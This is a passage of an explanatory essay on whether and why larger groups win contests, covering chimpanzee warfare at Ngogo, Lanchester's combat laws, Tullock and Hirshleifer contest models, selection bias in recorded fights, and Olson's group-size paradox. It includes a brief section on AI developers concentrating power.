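# Why the larger side tends to win contests between groups, and when it does not

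## What it means for size to win

The larger side tends to win contests between groups, and winning tends to make it larger still. Military writers, economists and biologists all hold some version of this idea. A community of wild chimpanzees at Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, is a clear example. Between 1998 and 2008 its members killed 21 chimpanzees from neighbouring groups, 13 of them in one area to the northeast. In 2009 the community moved into that area, which added 6.4 square kilometres (22%) to its territory. In *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025) compared births and infant deaths before and after the move, allowing eight months for pregnancies already under way. Females bore 15 infants in the three years before and 37 in the three years after. An infant's chance of dying before age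 three fell from 41% to 8%.

This evidence comes from one community and one expansion, and the estimate for infants is imprecise. Their risk of death was 5.7 times as high before the move, with an interval from 1.5 to 21.5. Wood and colleagues found that the share of trees in fruit was no higher after the move, which is evidence against more fruit as the explanation for the drop in deaths. Nobody had an exact count of the neighbours, as *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* points out, so Ngogo's margin in numbers is a guess, though scientists know of no larger chimpanzee community. Still, the evidence that killing led to more land, and more land to more offspring, is unusually complete.

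### Three claims

"Size wins" may mean any of three things: that the larger side wins more often than not, that a side's strength grows faster than its size, so that doubling the side more than doubles its strength, or that winning makes a side larger, so that power concentrates over time. The Ngogo births are evidence about the third claim. They don't show whether strength grows faster than size, and they are only a single case for judging how often the larger side wins.

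*Size* is what a side can bring to a contest, whether members, money, output or computing power. Ngogo's 154 chimpanzees in early 2010 are one example, and an AI company's stock of chips is another. A *contest* is a rivalry in which the sides spend effort or resources and one side's gain is at least partly the other's loss. A lawsuit is a contest because both sides pay lawyers and one side pays any damages the other wins.

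The animal evidence on win rates is fairly good. Gareta García, van de Waal and colleagues (2026), in *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size*, gathered 33 studies of conflicts between animal groups. Larger groups won more often than chance would predict in 25 studies, size made no detectable difference in seven, and the smaller group won more often in one, on vervet monkeys. But the tally records only whether larger groups won more often in each study, not how much more often. Given enough fights, a species in which the larger group wins 55% of the time would count the same as one in which it wins 95%, so the tally can't show whether a lead in numbers raises the chance of winning more than proportionally.

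Proportionality is a question of *returns to scale*, the way strength grows with size. Returns are increasing if doubling size more than doubles strength, and diminishing if it less than doubles it: two people can carry a sofa that neither could lift alone, while a ninth and tenth pair of hands on the same sofa add next to nothing. A formula that Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, takes from the economist Gordon Tullock shows that a side can win more often without any increasing returns:

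$$p_1/p_2 = (C_1/C_2)^m$$

Here $p$ is a side's chance of winning, $C$ is the effort it spends, and $m$ is the *decisiveness* of the contest. If one side spends twice as much effort as the other and $m$ is 1, its odds are proportional to its effort, at two to one, and it wins 67% of the time. When $m$ is 0.5, its odds are only 1.4 to one, much less than proportional, but it still wins more often than not (59% of the time). The advantage is more than proportional only when $m$ is above 1. When $m$ is 3, for example, the odds are eight to one and the side wins 89% of the time.

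Increasing returns do not guarantee that the larger side wins. In *On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare*, Vandenbroucke (2024) states the square law of combat, under which an army's strength is the quality of its soldiers times the square of their number. By this law, 200 soldiers of quality 1 (strength 40,000) lose to 100 soldiers of quality 5 (strength 50,000). Harrison (2013), in *The Economics of Coercion and Conflict*, describes a related effect in real armies. Standing and fighting is safer for a soldier when others also stand and more dangerous when they run, so an army tends either to hold or to collapse all at once. A small army could therefore beat a much larger one by breaking it up, as at Marathon in 490 BC, where a Greek force routed a Persian one five to ten times its size. Harrison argues that numbers became decisive only when both armies could suffer a great defeat and stay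 together. Mass armies began to be able to do this in Napoleon's time, and this ability made the two world wars contests of resources.

Winning can make a side larger even when being larger doesn't help it win. Suppose two players start with ten coins each and bet one coin at a time on a fair toss. The richer player has no advantage on any toss, but one player will end up with all twenty coins, after a hundred tosses on average, because winnings carry over. Conversely, a side can win nearly every time and gain nothing lasting if the prize is a tree of ripe figs, or if the side loses as much in each victory as it gains.

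Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, expects one side to dominate in the long run, because each success makes the next easier, unless decisiveness is fairly low. Ngogo's later history suggests another limit. The community grew to almost 200 members and then split permanently in two, as Sandel, He and colleagues (2026) documented in *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees*. They suspect that its males had become too numerous to keep up ties with one another. The expansion of 2009 may also have weakened cohesion by reducing the threat from rival groups, according to *Lethal conflict during the fission of a Chimpanzee group* (2026), a detailed summary of the study by Sciency Thoughts. These are explanations after the fact for one event, and other possible causes include the deaths of five adult males in 2014 and a change of dominant male in 2015.

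### Members, wealth and effort

Whether the larger side won after a chimpanzee community split in two depends on what one counts. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* puts the new Western group at 83 chimpanzees and the Central group at 107, with 10 and 30 males over the age of 12 respectively. Yet the Western group did the attacking, and between 2018 and 2024 researchers recorded seven lethal attacks on adult Central males and 17 on infants. By both counts, the smaller group won. But several Western chimpanzees took part in every attack, and their group was the more cohesive, so the number that mattered may have been how many chimpanzees each side had at the attack.

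*Free riding* can weaken a large group. Members free ride when they leave the effort to others but share in what the group wins. For example, a capuchin monkey that flees from intruders still feeds in the range that its companions defend. *Cheating monkeys undermine group strength in enemy territory* reports playback experiments that simulated intrusions by rival capuchin groups and showed that free riding does weaken large groups.

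Even a group whose members are all willing to fight can suffer from *coordination cost*, the lost time, errors and conflicting aims that arise because its members must act together. Gareta García and colleagues found that larger groups of vervet monkeys spread over more ground, and that a group more scattered than its rival was less likely to win. The smallest of three groups was most often 20 to 50 metres across, and the largest more than 100. The fights came from only four groups, so the finding may not apply widely, but it offers a reason other than shirking why large groups might lose.

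Both problems can affect a *coalition*, a set of separate actors who pool their strength against a rival while keeping their own interests, as Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia did against Napoleon. A coalition's nominal size is the combined size of its members, but the strength it can use depends on how much each member is willing to contribute to the common cause.

The richer side can put less effort into a contest than the poorer side. Hirshleifer (1991) argues in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders have good reason to put a larger share of their resources into the struggle, and that they often gain on richer ones as a result. For example, a side with 100 might spend 10 while a side with 40 spends 20. But when a contest is highly decisive, the richer side pulls further ahead.

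How much a side wants the prize also matters. In one of Hirshleifer's worked examples from 1989, neither side is larger and a unit of effort is equally effective for both, but the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The outcome depends on the difference between their efforts, whereas Tullock's formula uses the ratio. The side that values the prize more puts in about 66 units of effort and takes 93% of the prize. The other side does best to make no effort and keep the remaining 7%, so there is no fight to record.

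### Which fights get recorded

This kind of yielding makes it harder to measure the advantage of size by counting winners. A side that expects to lose usually gives way or settles, so the fights that do take place are an unrepresentative sample of all rivalries.

In Harrison's simplest model, a side that faces a demand resists only if its chance of winning exceeds the cost of fighting as a share of the prize. Suppose there are 100 pairs of rivals and that cost is 20% of the prize. In 50 pairs the sides are far apart in strength, and the larger would win 90% of fights. In the other 50 they are close, and the larger would win 60%. If every pair fought, the larger side would win 45 fights in the first group and 30 in the second, or 75 in all. But in the unequal pairs the smaller side has only a 10% chance of winning, so it gives up the prize without fighting. It resists only in the close pairs,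 where its chance is 40%. The record therefore contains only the 50 close fights, of which the larger side wins 30, or 60%. This understates the advantage of size because it omits the 50 prizes that the larger side took without a fight.

George Priest and Benjamin Klein analysed this problem for lawsuits in 1984, and Klerman and Lee (2025) work through the arithmetic in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*. In the model, both parties misjudge the facts a little. When the facts seem to lie right at the legal standard, the plaintiff may expect a 50% chance of winning while the defendant puts that chance at 16%. When the facts seem to lie far from the standard, an equally large disagreement about them produces estimates of 2.2% and 0.1%. A case goes to trial only when the gap between the two estimates exceeds what a settlement would save, as a share of the damages. If settling would save a fifth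 of the damages, the close case goes to trial and the clear one settles. The data have given only modest support to Priest and Klein's prediction that plaintiffs would tend towards winning half of all trials. Their more basic point, that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, has held up well.

It can also be hard to tell how closely matched two sides are, because small sides that choose to fight may have strengths that a head count misses. According to University of Exeter's *Meerkat groups that contain pups can win fights despite inferior numbers*, small wolf packs with more males can overcome larger packs, and meerkats with pups to feed seem to fight with more motivation. If groups like these fight while ordinary small groups retreat, being small will look like less of a handicap than it is.

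The bias can also run the other way. Gartner and Siverson (1996), in *War Expansion and War Outcome*, argue that states that start wars choose targets that they expect to beat and that they expect nobody to help. The outcomes of wars between 1816 and 1975 fit this argument, since initiators won most often in wars of one against one and least often when the target received help. An initiator need not be the larger side. But if the larger side in the 100 pairs attacks only in the 50 uneven ones, and the targets resist, it wins 45 of 50 recorded fights, or 90%. The larger side's recorded win rate can therefore be 60%, 75% or 90% for the same rivals with the same strengths, depending on who chooses which fights take place.

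Victims sometimes resist even when they are almost certain to lose, as Poland did against Germany in 1939. Harrison's explanations include honour and national identity, but he treats Hitler's unwillingness to keep any bargain as enough to rule out a deal, since Poland would have gained nothing by yielding. *Close encounters of the friendly kind* cites some primate studies in which fights intensify when groups are close in size, and others in which a group with a clear advantage is the more likely to escalate.

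Counting only who wins fights therefore understates the advantage of size where weak sides can yield with little loss, and overstates it where strong sides choose opponents they can beat. Recording who ended up with the prize, whether or not there was a fight, corrects for the yielding. Pairing sides at random in an experiment removes both biases, but historians can't do this.

### Why it matters for AI

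With AI, the claim about growth matters most. If a lead helps its owner build the next lead, a few developers or states could end up too far ahead to challenge. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how the first project to automate AI research might repeatedly use its systems to improve its systems, and pull so far ahead that competitors never catch up. Nothing today is close to that; by the same source's figures, no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP. 80,000 Hours ranks the danger among the world's most pressing problems but calls its scope highly uncertain. It acknowledges that the feedback might fade and let laggards catch up, or that competition might keep strong models in many hands. The evidence on the question comes from mathematical models, experiments with people, field studies of animals, statistics of battles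 and wars, histories of coalitions and markets, measurements of the AI industry, and models of an economy run by AI.

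## Mathematical models of a fight between unequal sides

A mathematical model can show how much advantage size would give under stated conditions, and which of those conditions the advantage depends on, but it cannot show that larger sides do win. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester (1916) built the best-known models of this kind in *Aircraft in Warfare*. Military writers of his day agreed that a commander should concentrate his forces. Lanchester wanted to quantify the benefit of doing so, and found that it depends on the weapons.

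### Aimed fire

Suppose that every fighter can see and shoot at any enemy, and hits enemies at a steady rate. The number of fighters a side loses each minute is then proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. Let $B$ and $R$ be the numbers still fighting on the blue and red sides, $b$ the rate at which one blue fighter puts red fighters out of action, and $r$ the rate at which one red fighter does the same to blue. The losses are

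$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -rR, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = -bB$$

Dividing the blue equation by the red one removes time and leaves $bB\,dB = rR\,dR$. Since $B\,dB$ is half the change in $B^2$, the quantities $bB^2$ and $rR^2$ fall by equal amounts throughout the battle, and the difference between them never changes:

$$bB^2 - rR^2 = bB_0^2 - rR_0^2$$

Here $B_0$ and $R_0$ are the starting numbers. This is the square law, where $bB^2$ and $rR^2$ are the two sides' strengths. If both sides fight to the last man, the stronger side wins, and the difference in strength determines the number of survivors.

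If 1,000 fighters face 500 who are just as good, the difference between the squares of their numbers is 1,000,000 minus 250,000, or 750,000. The square root of that, about 866, is the number the larger side has left after wiping out the smaller, so it loses only 134. At the start, the smaller side loses twice as many fighters a minute as the larger from a force half the size, so it shrinks four times as fast in proportion. Its disadvantage grows as the battle goes on. When it is down to 250, the larger side still has about 901, and the *force ratio* (the number of fighters on one side divided by the number on the other) has risen from 2 to 3.6.

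The 500 would have to be four times as effective as their enemies to draw, because $4 \times 500^2 = 1{,}000^2$. Lanchester did a similar calculation for the machine gun, assuming that one gunner can do as much damage as sixteen riflemen. By the square law, it takes 250 gunners to replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen, rather than the 63 you would get by dividing 1,000 by sixteen. Each gunner replaces only four riflemen because the enemy aims at him the fire that four riflemen would have shared, so he lasts a quarter as long.

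A heavily outnumbered force inflicts very few losses under Lanchester's square law. If 100 fighters meet 1,000 equally good ones in the open, all 100 fall and the larger side loses five.

### Single combat and unaimed fire

The larger side has less of an advantage when its extra fighters can't reach the enemy. In a line of swordsmen, or in a narrow pass, men fight one on one while the rest wait behind them. If the men are equally good, each side is equally likely to win a duel, so both lose men at the same rate however many are waiting. When 1,000 meet 500 in this way, 500 of the larger side survive. The smaller side can draw if its men are only twice as effective.

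Modern weapons can produce the same result if nobody aims at individuals. Imagine both sides firing into a stretch of ground where they know the enemy to be. The more fighters the ground holds, the more often a shot hits one of them. Losses now depend on the number of targets as well as the number of shooters:

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -rRB, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = -bBR$$

The rates $b$ and $r$ are now per enemy present. Dividing one equation by the other cancels the sizes of the two forces and leaves $b\,dB = r\,dR$, so $bB - rR$ stays constant during the fight. This is the *linear law*, under which a side's strength is its effectiveness times its number. A larger force fires more shots, but it is also a larger target, and the two effects cancel.

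Which of two forces is likely to win can therefore depend on the range. In another of Lanchester's examples, 100 machine-gunners, each worth sixteen riflemen, face 1,200 riflemen. At long range, where both sides fire at areas, the gunners have a strength of 1,600 against 1,200 and should win. But if the riflemen advance until everyone can pick a target, and lose half their number on the way, the remaining 600 have a strength of 360,000 against the gunners' 160,000. A larger force thus has reason to accept heavy losses to reach a position where it can use all its weapons. A smaller force does better to stay hidden or to fight where few enemies can attack it at once.

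### Facing enemies one at a time

Under aimed fire, dividing a force also weakens it. If 1,000 fighters meet two forces of 500 in turn, they have about 866 left after the first battle and 707 after the second. If the two forces join before fighting, the 1,000 can only draw. Under the linear law, dividing the force makes no difference, and the result is a draw either way, because the 1,000 would lose 500 in each of the two separate battles.

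Groups gain by joining forces because fighting strength has increasing returns to scale. Lanchester's own example has an army of 50,000 meeting armies of 40,000 and 30,000. If it fights them in turn, the contest is even, since 5² = 4² + 3². If they unite, their strength is nearly twice that of the 50,000, at 7² to 5², or 49 to 25. Lanchester concluded that a Royal Navy battle fleet split into equal halves, which an enemy could attack separately, would need about 40% more ships to be as strong as a single fleet. A coalition's total numbers similarly overstate its strength if its members fight at different times or in different places, even when every member fights as hard as it can.

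### How far strength decides the outcome

In these equations the stronger side always wins. A force of 1,001 is certain to beat an equally good force of 1,000, which is plainly too strong. Economists' *contest success functions*, which turn the two sides' efforts into chances of winning, allow for luck. Tullock's formula, written as the chance that a side with effort $x$ beats a side with effort $y$, is

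$$p = \frac{x^m}{x^m + y^m}$$

where $m$ is again the decisiveness. For a side that puts in twice its rival's effort, the chance rises from 67% when $m$ is 1 to 80% when it is 2 and 94% when it is 4. Hirshleifer points out that a Lanchester battle is the limiting case in which $m$ is infinite. The 2 in the square law is therefore something different from a decisiveness of 2. It measures how fast strength grows with numbers, while $m$ measures how reliably the stronger side wins.

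Decisiveness can be interpreted as how little luck affects the outcome. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe a proof that the formula follows if each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor of a particular kind, and the better performance wins. The less the random factor varies, the higher $m$ is. They also give a version in which one side, such as a defender, has a built-in advantage. If a defender would win two thirds of fights at equal effort and $m$ is 1, an attacker must put in twice as much effort as the defender to have an even chance. When they wrote, they knew of no empirical estimates of these functions, so the formula showed what a given decisiveness would imply but not how decisive a real war or lawsuit is.

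Because Tullock's formula uses a ratio, 20 against 10 gives the same odds as 200 against 100. The formula that Hirshleifer used for the prize worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other depends on the difference instead:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(y - x)}}$$

The constant $k$ sets how much each unit of difference affects the odds. If $k$ is 0.04, a side with 20 units against 10 wins 60% of the time, and a side with 200 against 100 wins 98%. A side with 110 against 100 also wins 60% of the time by the difference formula, compared with 52% by the ratio formula at $m = 1$. In the difference formula, an extra unit always raises the chance of winning most when the sides are level, which Hirshleifer thought more realistic for war. In the ratio formula with $m = 3$, an extra unit helps most when a side has about 79 units against 100.

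The two formulas also give different results for a side that makes no effort. Under the ratio formula, that side loses everything to a rival who makes any effort at all, so the two sides will not both stay idle, because either could win the whole prize with a tiny effort. Under the difference formula, a side that makes no effort still keeps a share of the prize. Suppose $k$ is 0.04, the prize is worth 100 to each side, and neither is making an effort. One unit of effort would raise a side's share by about one percentage point, a gain of about 1, which only offsets the effort. Neither side gains by starting a fight, and each keeps 50. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, find that when luck plays a large or moderate part in such contests, at most one contender makes any effort, however many there are.

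Hirshleifer expected the ratio formula to suit an open battlefield where both sides are well informed and their weapons stay effective. He thought the difference formula was more suitable where the loser can take refuge and the winner gets tired or distracted. If two rivals both grow tenfold, their odds stay the same under the ratio formula, but the larger one becomes much more likely to win under the difference formula.

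### The paradox of power

Hirshleifer's "paradox of power" is that poorer contenders often gain on richer ones. It comes from a model in which each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Everything the two sides produce goes into a common pool, which they share according to the ratio formula.

Suppose the richer side has 100 units of resources, the poorer side has 50, and $m$ is 1. When either side moves a unit from production to fighting, the pool shrinks by one unit, and each side bears that loss in proportion to its share. The side that fights less has the smaller share, so it bears less of the loss. It also gains more from an extra unit of fighting. It therefore has more reason to increase its effort, so the two efforts converge.

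Garfinkel and Skaperdas solve the model for sides that are equally productive. Each side spends $m/(m+1)$ of the two sides' average resources on fighting. In the example, that is 37.5 units each, which is 37.5% of the richer side's resources and 75% of the poorer side's. The pool is then 75, half of what it would have been without fighting, and each side takes 37.5, even though the richer side started with twice as much as the poorer.

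The lead disappears completely only while the poorer side can afford to match its rival. Its resources must exceed $m/(m+2)$ of the richer side's, and when they are half as large, they fall to that limit at a decisiveness of 2. At that point the poorer side is putting everything it has into fighting. If $m$ is any higher, the richer side outspends it:

| Decisiveness ($m$) | Richer side's fighting effort | Poorer side's fighting effort | Pool left to share | Richer side's share |
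|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 75 | 50% |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 3 | 55.7 | 50 | 44.3 | 58% |
| 4 | 58.4 | 50 | 41.6 | 65% |
| 5 | 59.5 | 50 | 40.5 | 71% |

The richer side started with 67% of all resources, so fighting narrows the gap as long as its share of the pool stays below 67%. Its share rises above that when the decisiveness $m$ exceeds about 4.3. This turning point is lower when the sides are more unequal. It is about 3.4 if one side has three times the resources of the other, and about 3 if it has ten times. Even above the turning point, the richer side gains only in relative terms. When $m = 5$, it starts with 100 units and ends with about 29.

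Being better at production can even be a handicap. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, the more productive side fights less because it gives up more output for each unit of resources it puts into fighting. If it is twice as productive as its rival and $m$ is 1, its chance of winning is only 41%, provided that neither side runs out of resources. This result depends on the assumption that all of both sides' output can be captured. A side that could protect most of its output would have less to fear from a poor and aggressive neighbour.

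A fixed prize from outside gives a similar result without this assumption. In *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of lecture notes, two nations compete for a prize with $m$ equal to 1. If they are equally skilled, each does best to spend a quarter of the prize's value, even if one is richer. For a prize of 100, each spends 25 and wins half the time. If the poorer nation has less than 25, it spends all it has, and its chance of winning falls, but slowly. A nation with 9 to spend still wins 30% of the time, because its richer rival does best to spend only 21. The rival could spend 81 and win 90% of the time, but the extra 60 would add only 20 to its expected winnings.

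### How advantages accumulate

*Gambler's ruin*, a game in which two players bet coins on a fair toss, can also show how a small edge builds up. Suppose two sides hold ten units between them and fight for one unit at a time. If both sides are equally likely to win each fight, a side's chance of ending up with all ten units equals its starting share, so a side with six units has a 60% chance.

Now suppose that the side with six units wins each fight with probability 0.6. Let $h_i$ be its chance of taking everything when it holds $i$ units. After one more fight it has $i+1$ units with probability 0.6 or $i-1$ with probability 0.4, so $h_i = 0.6\,h_{i+1} + 0.4\,h_{i-1}$. Rearranging this gives

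$$h_{i+1} - h_i = \tfrac{2}{3}\,(h_i - h_{i-1})$$

Each further unit therefore adds two thirds as much to the chance as the unit before it. Since the chance is 0 with no units and 1 with all ten,

$$h_6 = \frac{1 - (2/3)^6}{1 - (2/3)^{10}} \approx 0.93$$

A side's chance of taking everything depends mostly on its edge in each fight. A side that wins 60% of fights takes everything 82% of the time, even if it starts with only four units. A smaller edge is enough if the fights are many and small. For example, a side that starts with 60 of 100 units and wins just 51% of one-unit fights takes everything about 93% of the time.

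A weaker side should therefore avoid a long series of small fights, because luck matters more when there are fewer fights. Suppose the two sides have ten units between them, and the weaker side has four and wins 40% of fights. If it stakes one unit per fight, it has a 7% chance of taking all ten. If it stakes everything it has each time, or only what it needs to finish its rival when that is less, its chance rises to 27%.

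The 93% figure depends on the stronger side keeping its edge even after it falls behind. That makes sense if the edge comes from skill, but a few early losses reverse an edge that comes only from size. Suppose instead that each side's chance of winning a fight follows the ratio formula, with its current holdings as its effort. At $m = 1$ the side with six units again wins the first fight 60% of the time, but its chance of taking everything is only 75%. That chance rises to 83% at $m = 2$ and 92% at $m = 4$. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) models the same feedback in a whole society, where families compete by accumulating power, which raises their chance of winning conflicts over resources. The model predicts whether a society tends towards equality, oligarchy or dictatorship.

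Gambler's ruin also assumes that fighting destroys nothing. In a Lanchester battle, the winner suffers losses too. The 1,000 fighters who beat 500 have 866 left, and a fresh force of 900 nearby would beat them. Victory makes a side larger for its next fight only if the prize more than replaces its losses before that fight begins.

### Terrain, retreat and the choice to fight

Lanchester knew that his equations omitted morale and leadership, and he thought a formula could no more measure them than weight could measure the quality of wine. He replied to critics that anyone who compares the size of two armies is already relying on arithmetic. *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice* (Johnson, 1989) lists among the law's assumptions that both sides commit all their forces at the start, no reinforcements arrive, and hitting rates stay constant. Johnson reports mixed results from tests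 on real battles. Lanchester had expected the law to fit air combat well, but Horwood, MacKay and Price found that air combat does not follow it.

Some of the omitted factors can be added to the equations easily. *Targeting, Deployment and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements* (Atkinson, Kress and MacKay, 2021) first considers a side that cannot tell which enemies it has already put out of action and so wastes more and more shots on them. Its strength still grows with the square of its numbers, rather than following the linear law, but is half what it would otherwise be. To compensate, it must double its effectiveness or bring 41% more fighters.

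Terrain can be a much greater handicap. In the 1982 Lebanon war, an Israeli battalion of 30 tanks was approaching the village of Ein-A-Tinna in single file. As the leading tank rounded a horseshoe bend, about six Syrian tanks hit it, then the tank that took its place, and then a third. The battalion commander withdrew to regroup.

Atkinson and colleagues show how such a road changes the square law. If only a fraction $\mu$ of a force can fight at once, and the rest step in to replace losses, its strength is multiplied by $\mu(2-\mu)$. A force that can use half its fighters at once keeps three quarters of its strength, so moderate crowding weakens it fairly little. But 30 tanks that must fight singly are worth fewer than eight in the open. They should still beat six. If the tanks were equally good, the equations imply that the battalion could have forced its way through but would have lost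 about 18 tanks, a loss the commander chose not to accept.

Willingness to take losses therefore adds to a side's strength. Under the square law, 866 fighters who will never withdraw can match 1,000 equally good fighters who will withdraw after losing half their number. An attacker's handicaps can also combine. Atkinson and colleagues consider an attacker that can use only a third of its force at once, gives up after losing three quarters of it, and can't tell which targets it has hit. Such an attacker needs about twice as many fighters as the defender, or fighters four times as good. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that effects like these may explain the old rule of thumb that attackers need three times the defender's numbers.

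Lanchester's equations start after both sides have decided to fight, and most contest models also assume that the contest takes place. If fighting uses up resources, both sides could do better by dividing the prize. In the example of two nations competing for a prize of 100, each nets 25 on average by fighting and would get 50 by splitting it peacefully. But under the ratio formula, either could then take nearly everything with a small surprise effort. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe another reason to fight, which is that advantages accumulate. Victory may weaken a rival for years, while a settlement has to be renewed repeatedly. A side that cares a great deal about the future may therefore choose war even though a settlement would leave it better off today.

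All these models treat a side as a single actor that decides how much effort to make. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel (2011) show in *Technological Determinants of the Group-Size Paradox* that when members each choose their own effort and the group's effort is the sum of theirs, free riding can leave a larger group no more likely to win than a smaller one.

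## Models of groups: free riding and the making of coalitions

Free riding may be worse in a large group, where each member has less reason to contribute. The economist Vilfredo Pareto imagined a measure that takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives a thousand francs to one person. The person who gains would work hard for the measure, the thousand would barely resist it, and it would probably pass. Pareto thought this explained why protectionists got a hearing so easily.

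Mancur Olson, another economist, generalized the point in 1965, writing that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". Esteban and Ray, in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, trace the claim to two causes. As a group grows, each member's contribution makes less difference to the outcome, and each member's share of the prize shrinks if they must divide it. If Olson is right, the smaller side should tend to win when members decide for themselves how much to contribute.

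*The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups* (Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke, 2023) starts from the "volunteer's dilemma", a simple game that illustrates the first cause. Everyone in a group gains 1 if at least one member does a task, but volunteering reduces a member's gain by $c$. Each member is willing to choose at random whether to volunteer only when the probability that nobody else volunteers is exactly $c$. In a group of $n$, the task then goes undone with probability $c^{n/(n-1)}$. If $c$ is 0.5, two people get the task done 75% of the time, but ten people only 54% of the time.

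### When large groups can pay

The players in that game are all alike, but Oliver and Marwell argue in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* that real groups contain a few members with unusual amounts of money or interest. They also argue that the effect of a group's size depends on how the cost of the common good changes with the number who use it.

Olson's argument works when a member's cost rises in proportion to the amount contributed. Suppose anyone who buys a $500 computer terminal must share it equally with the whole department. In a department of ten, the buyer gets a tenth of its time, so the purchase makes sense only for someone who values full-time access at more than $5,000. In a department of 100, that figure is $50,000.

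But the cost of a campaign often doesn't depend on how many people benefit. Lobbying for a tax loophole, for example, may cost no more when it helps a thousand companies than when it helps one. Suppose that one person in a hundred is willing and able to pay the whole cost. A group of ten has about a 10% chance of containing such a person, a group of 100 has a 63% chance, and a group of 1,000 almost certainly contains one.

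A larger group may even need fewer contributors. In another of Oliver and Marwell's examples, computer users want a program that costs $125 and are willing to give $5 each on average. If everyone gives exactly $5, it takes 25 people to buy it. If the gifts vary with a standard deviation of $1, the 20 most generous people in a group of 100 can pay for it, while a group of 10,000 needs only its 16 most generous, because the larger group has more people willing to give well above the average.

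Oliver and Marwell also cite research on American campuses which found that the size of the student body was the only significant predictor of demonstrations and other disturbances. This is evidence that large groups act, which is surprising given Olson's argument, but it does not show that they win, and none of these examples involves an opponent.

### Two groups and one prize

Esteban and Ray's 2001 reply to Olson models opposing groups that compete for a prize. Each member chooses how much effort to make, taking everyone else's effort as given. A group's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, which is Tullock's ratio formula with a decisiveness of 1.

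The prize can have two parts. Each member of the winning group enjoys the shared part in full, just as all producers benefit from the same tariff. The members divide the other part, such as a sum of money, equally. If the shared part is worth $S$ to each member and the divided part is worth $D$ in total, each member of a winning group of $N$ people gains $w = S + D/N$.

The cost of each additional unit of effort also rises as a member does more. Someone who gives an hour a week to a cause gives up little, but the thirtieth hour may cut into sleep or paid work. Let the cost of effort $a$ be proportional to $a^b$. At $b = 1$ every unit costs the same, and at $b = 2$ doubling effort doubles the cost of one more unit.

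A member keeps adding effort until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. If all groups together make effort $A$ and group $i$ has a chance $p_i$ of winning, another unit of effort raises that chance by $(1-p_i)/A$. With the units chosen so that cost is $a^b/b$, the member stops where

$$\frac{(1-p_i)\,w_i}{A} = a_i^{\,b-1}$$

Members of the same group all make the same effort, so $a_i = p_iA/N_i$. With two groups, $1-p_1$ is simply $p_2$. Putting these into the equation for each group and dividing one by the other gives

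$$\left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)^{b} = \frac{w_1}{w_2}\left(\frac{N_1}{N_2}\right)^{b-1}$$

The first factor on the right represents Olson's problem, that a member of the larger group has less to gain if any of the prize must be divided. The second represents the larger group's advantage, that it can spread the work over more people and so avoid the last hours, which are the hardest. When the whole prize is money to be divided among the members, $w_1/w_2$ equals $N_2/N_1$, and the larger group's odds are $(N_1/N_2)^{(b-2)/b}$. When every member enjoys the whole prize, $w_1$ equals $w_2$ and the odds are $(N_1/N_2)^{(b-1)/b}$.

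For 200 members against 100, the results are:

| Cost exponent ($b$) | Effort per member of the larger group, as a share of the smaller group's (divided prize) | Larger group wins (divided prize) | Larger group wins (shared prize) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 44% | 56% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 59% |
| 3 | 63% | 56% | 61% |

Members of the larger group do less in every row, as Olson expected, but there are twice as many of them. At $b = 2$ and with a divided prize, members with half the stake make half the effort, so the two groups make the same total effort. When $b$ is higher, halving the stake cuts effort by less than half, because members give up their most burdensome effort first.

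Esteban and Ray's theorem covers any number of groups and prizes that are partly shared and partly divided. Let $\theta$ be the shared part as a fraction of what a member of the smaller group would gain. With a cost of $a^b$, the larger group is more likely to win whenever

$$\theta > 2 - b$$

When $b$ is above 2, the larger group is more likely to win even if the prize is all money. When $b$ is between 1 and 2, part of the prize must be a benefit that every member enjoys in full. For example, if $b$ is 1.5 and winning brings each member a benefit worth 1 and the group a sum of 100 to divide, the shared benefit makes up half of a member's gain in a group of 100. That just meets the condition, and a group of 200 then beats the group of 100 51% of the time, compared with 44% if the prize were all money. As a group grows, each member's portion of the money shrinks and the shared benefit makes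 up more of the gain, so beyond some size further growth always helps. Olson's result is certain for groups of every size only when each unit of effort is equally burdensome and the prize is entirely divided.

Whether large groups do well therefore depends on how sharply the difficulty of contributing increases as people give more. Esteban and Ray expect a sharp increase for people who contribute time, since a day has only 24 hours, and for poor people, who can't easily borrow. They expect a slower increase for rich groups that contribute money. Campaigns over welfare should then produce large groups, and campaigns over tariffs and tax cuts small ones. They also point to the maxim "divide and conquer", which would be bad advice if splitting an enemy into smaller groups made it more effective. These observations are informal. The model also doesn't allow anyone to lead, persuade or punish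 others.

The theorem supports only the claim that larger groups win more often. However steeply the cost of effort rises, a group of 200 beats a group of 100 at most two thirds of the time in this model, so the odds are never more than proportional to size. Winning more often may not make the members better off. At $b = 2$, each group has an even chance of winning a divided prize of 20,000, but a member of the larger group can expect 50 and a member of the smaller group 100, before the cost of effort. Esteban and Ray prove that members of larger groups always do worse than members of smaller ones when the prize is purely divided, and better when it is purely shared.

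### Efforts that depend on one another

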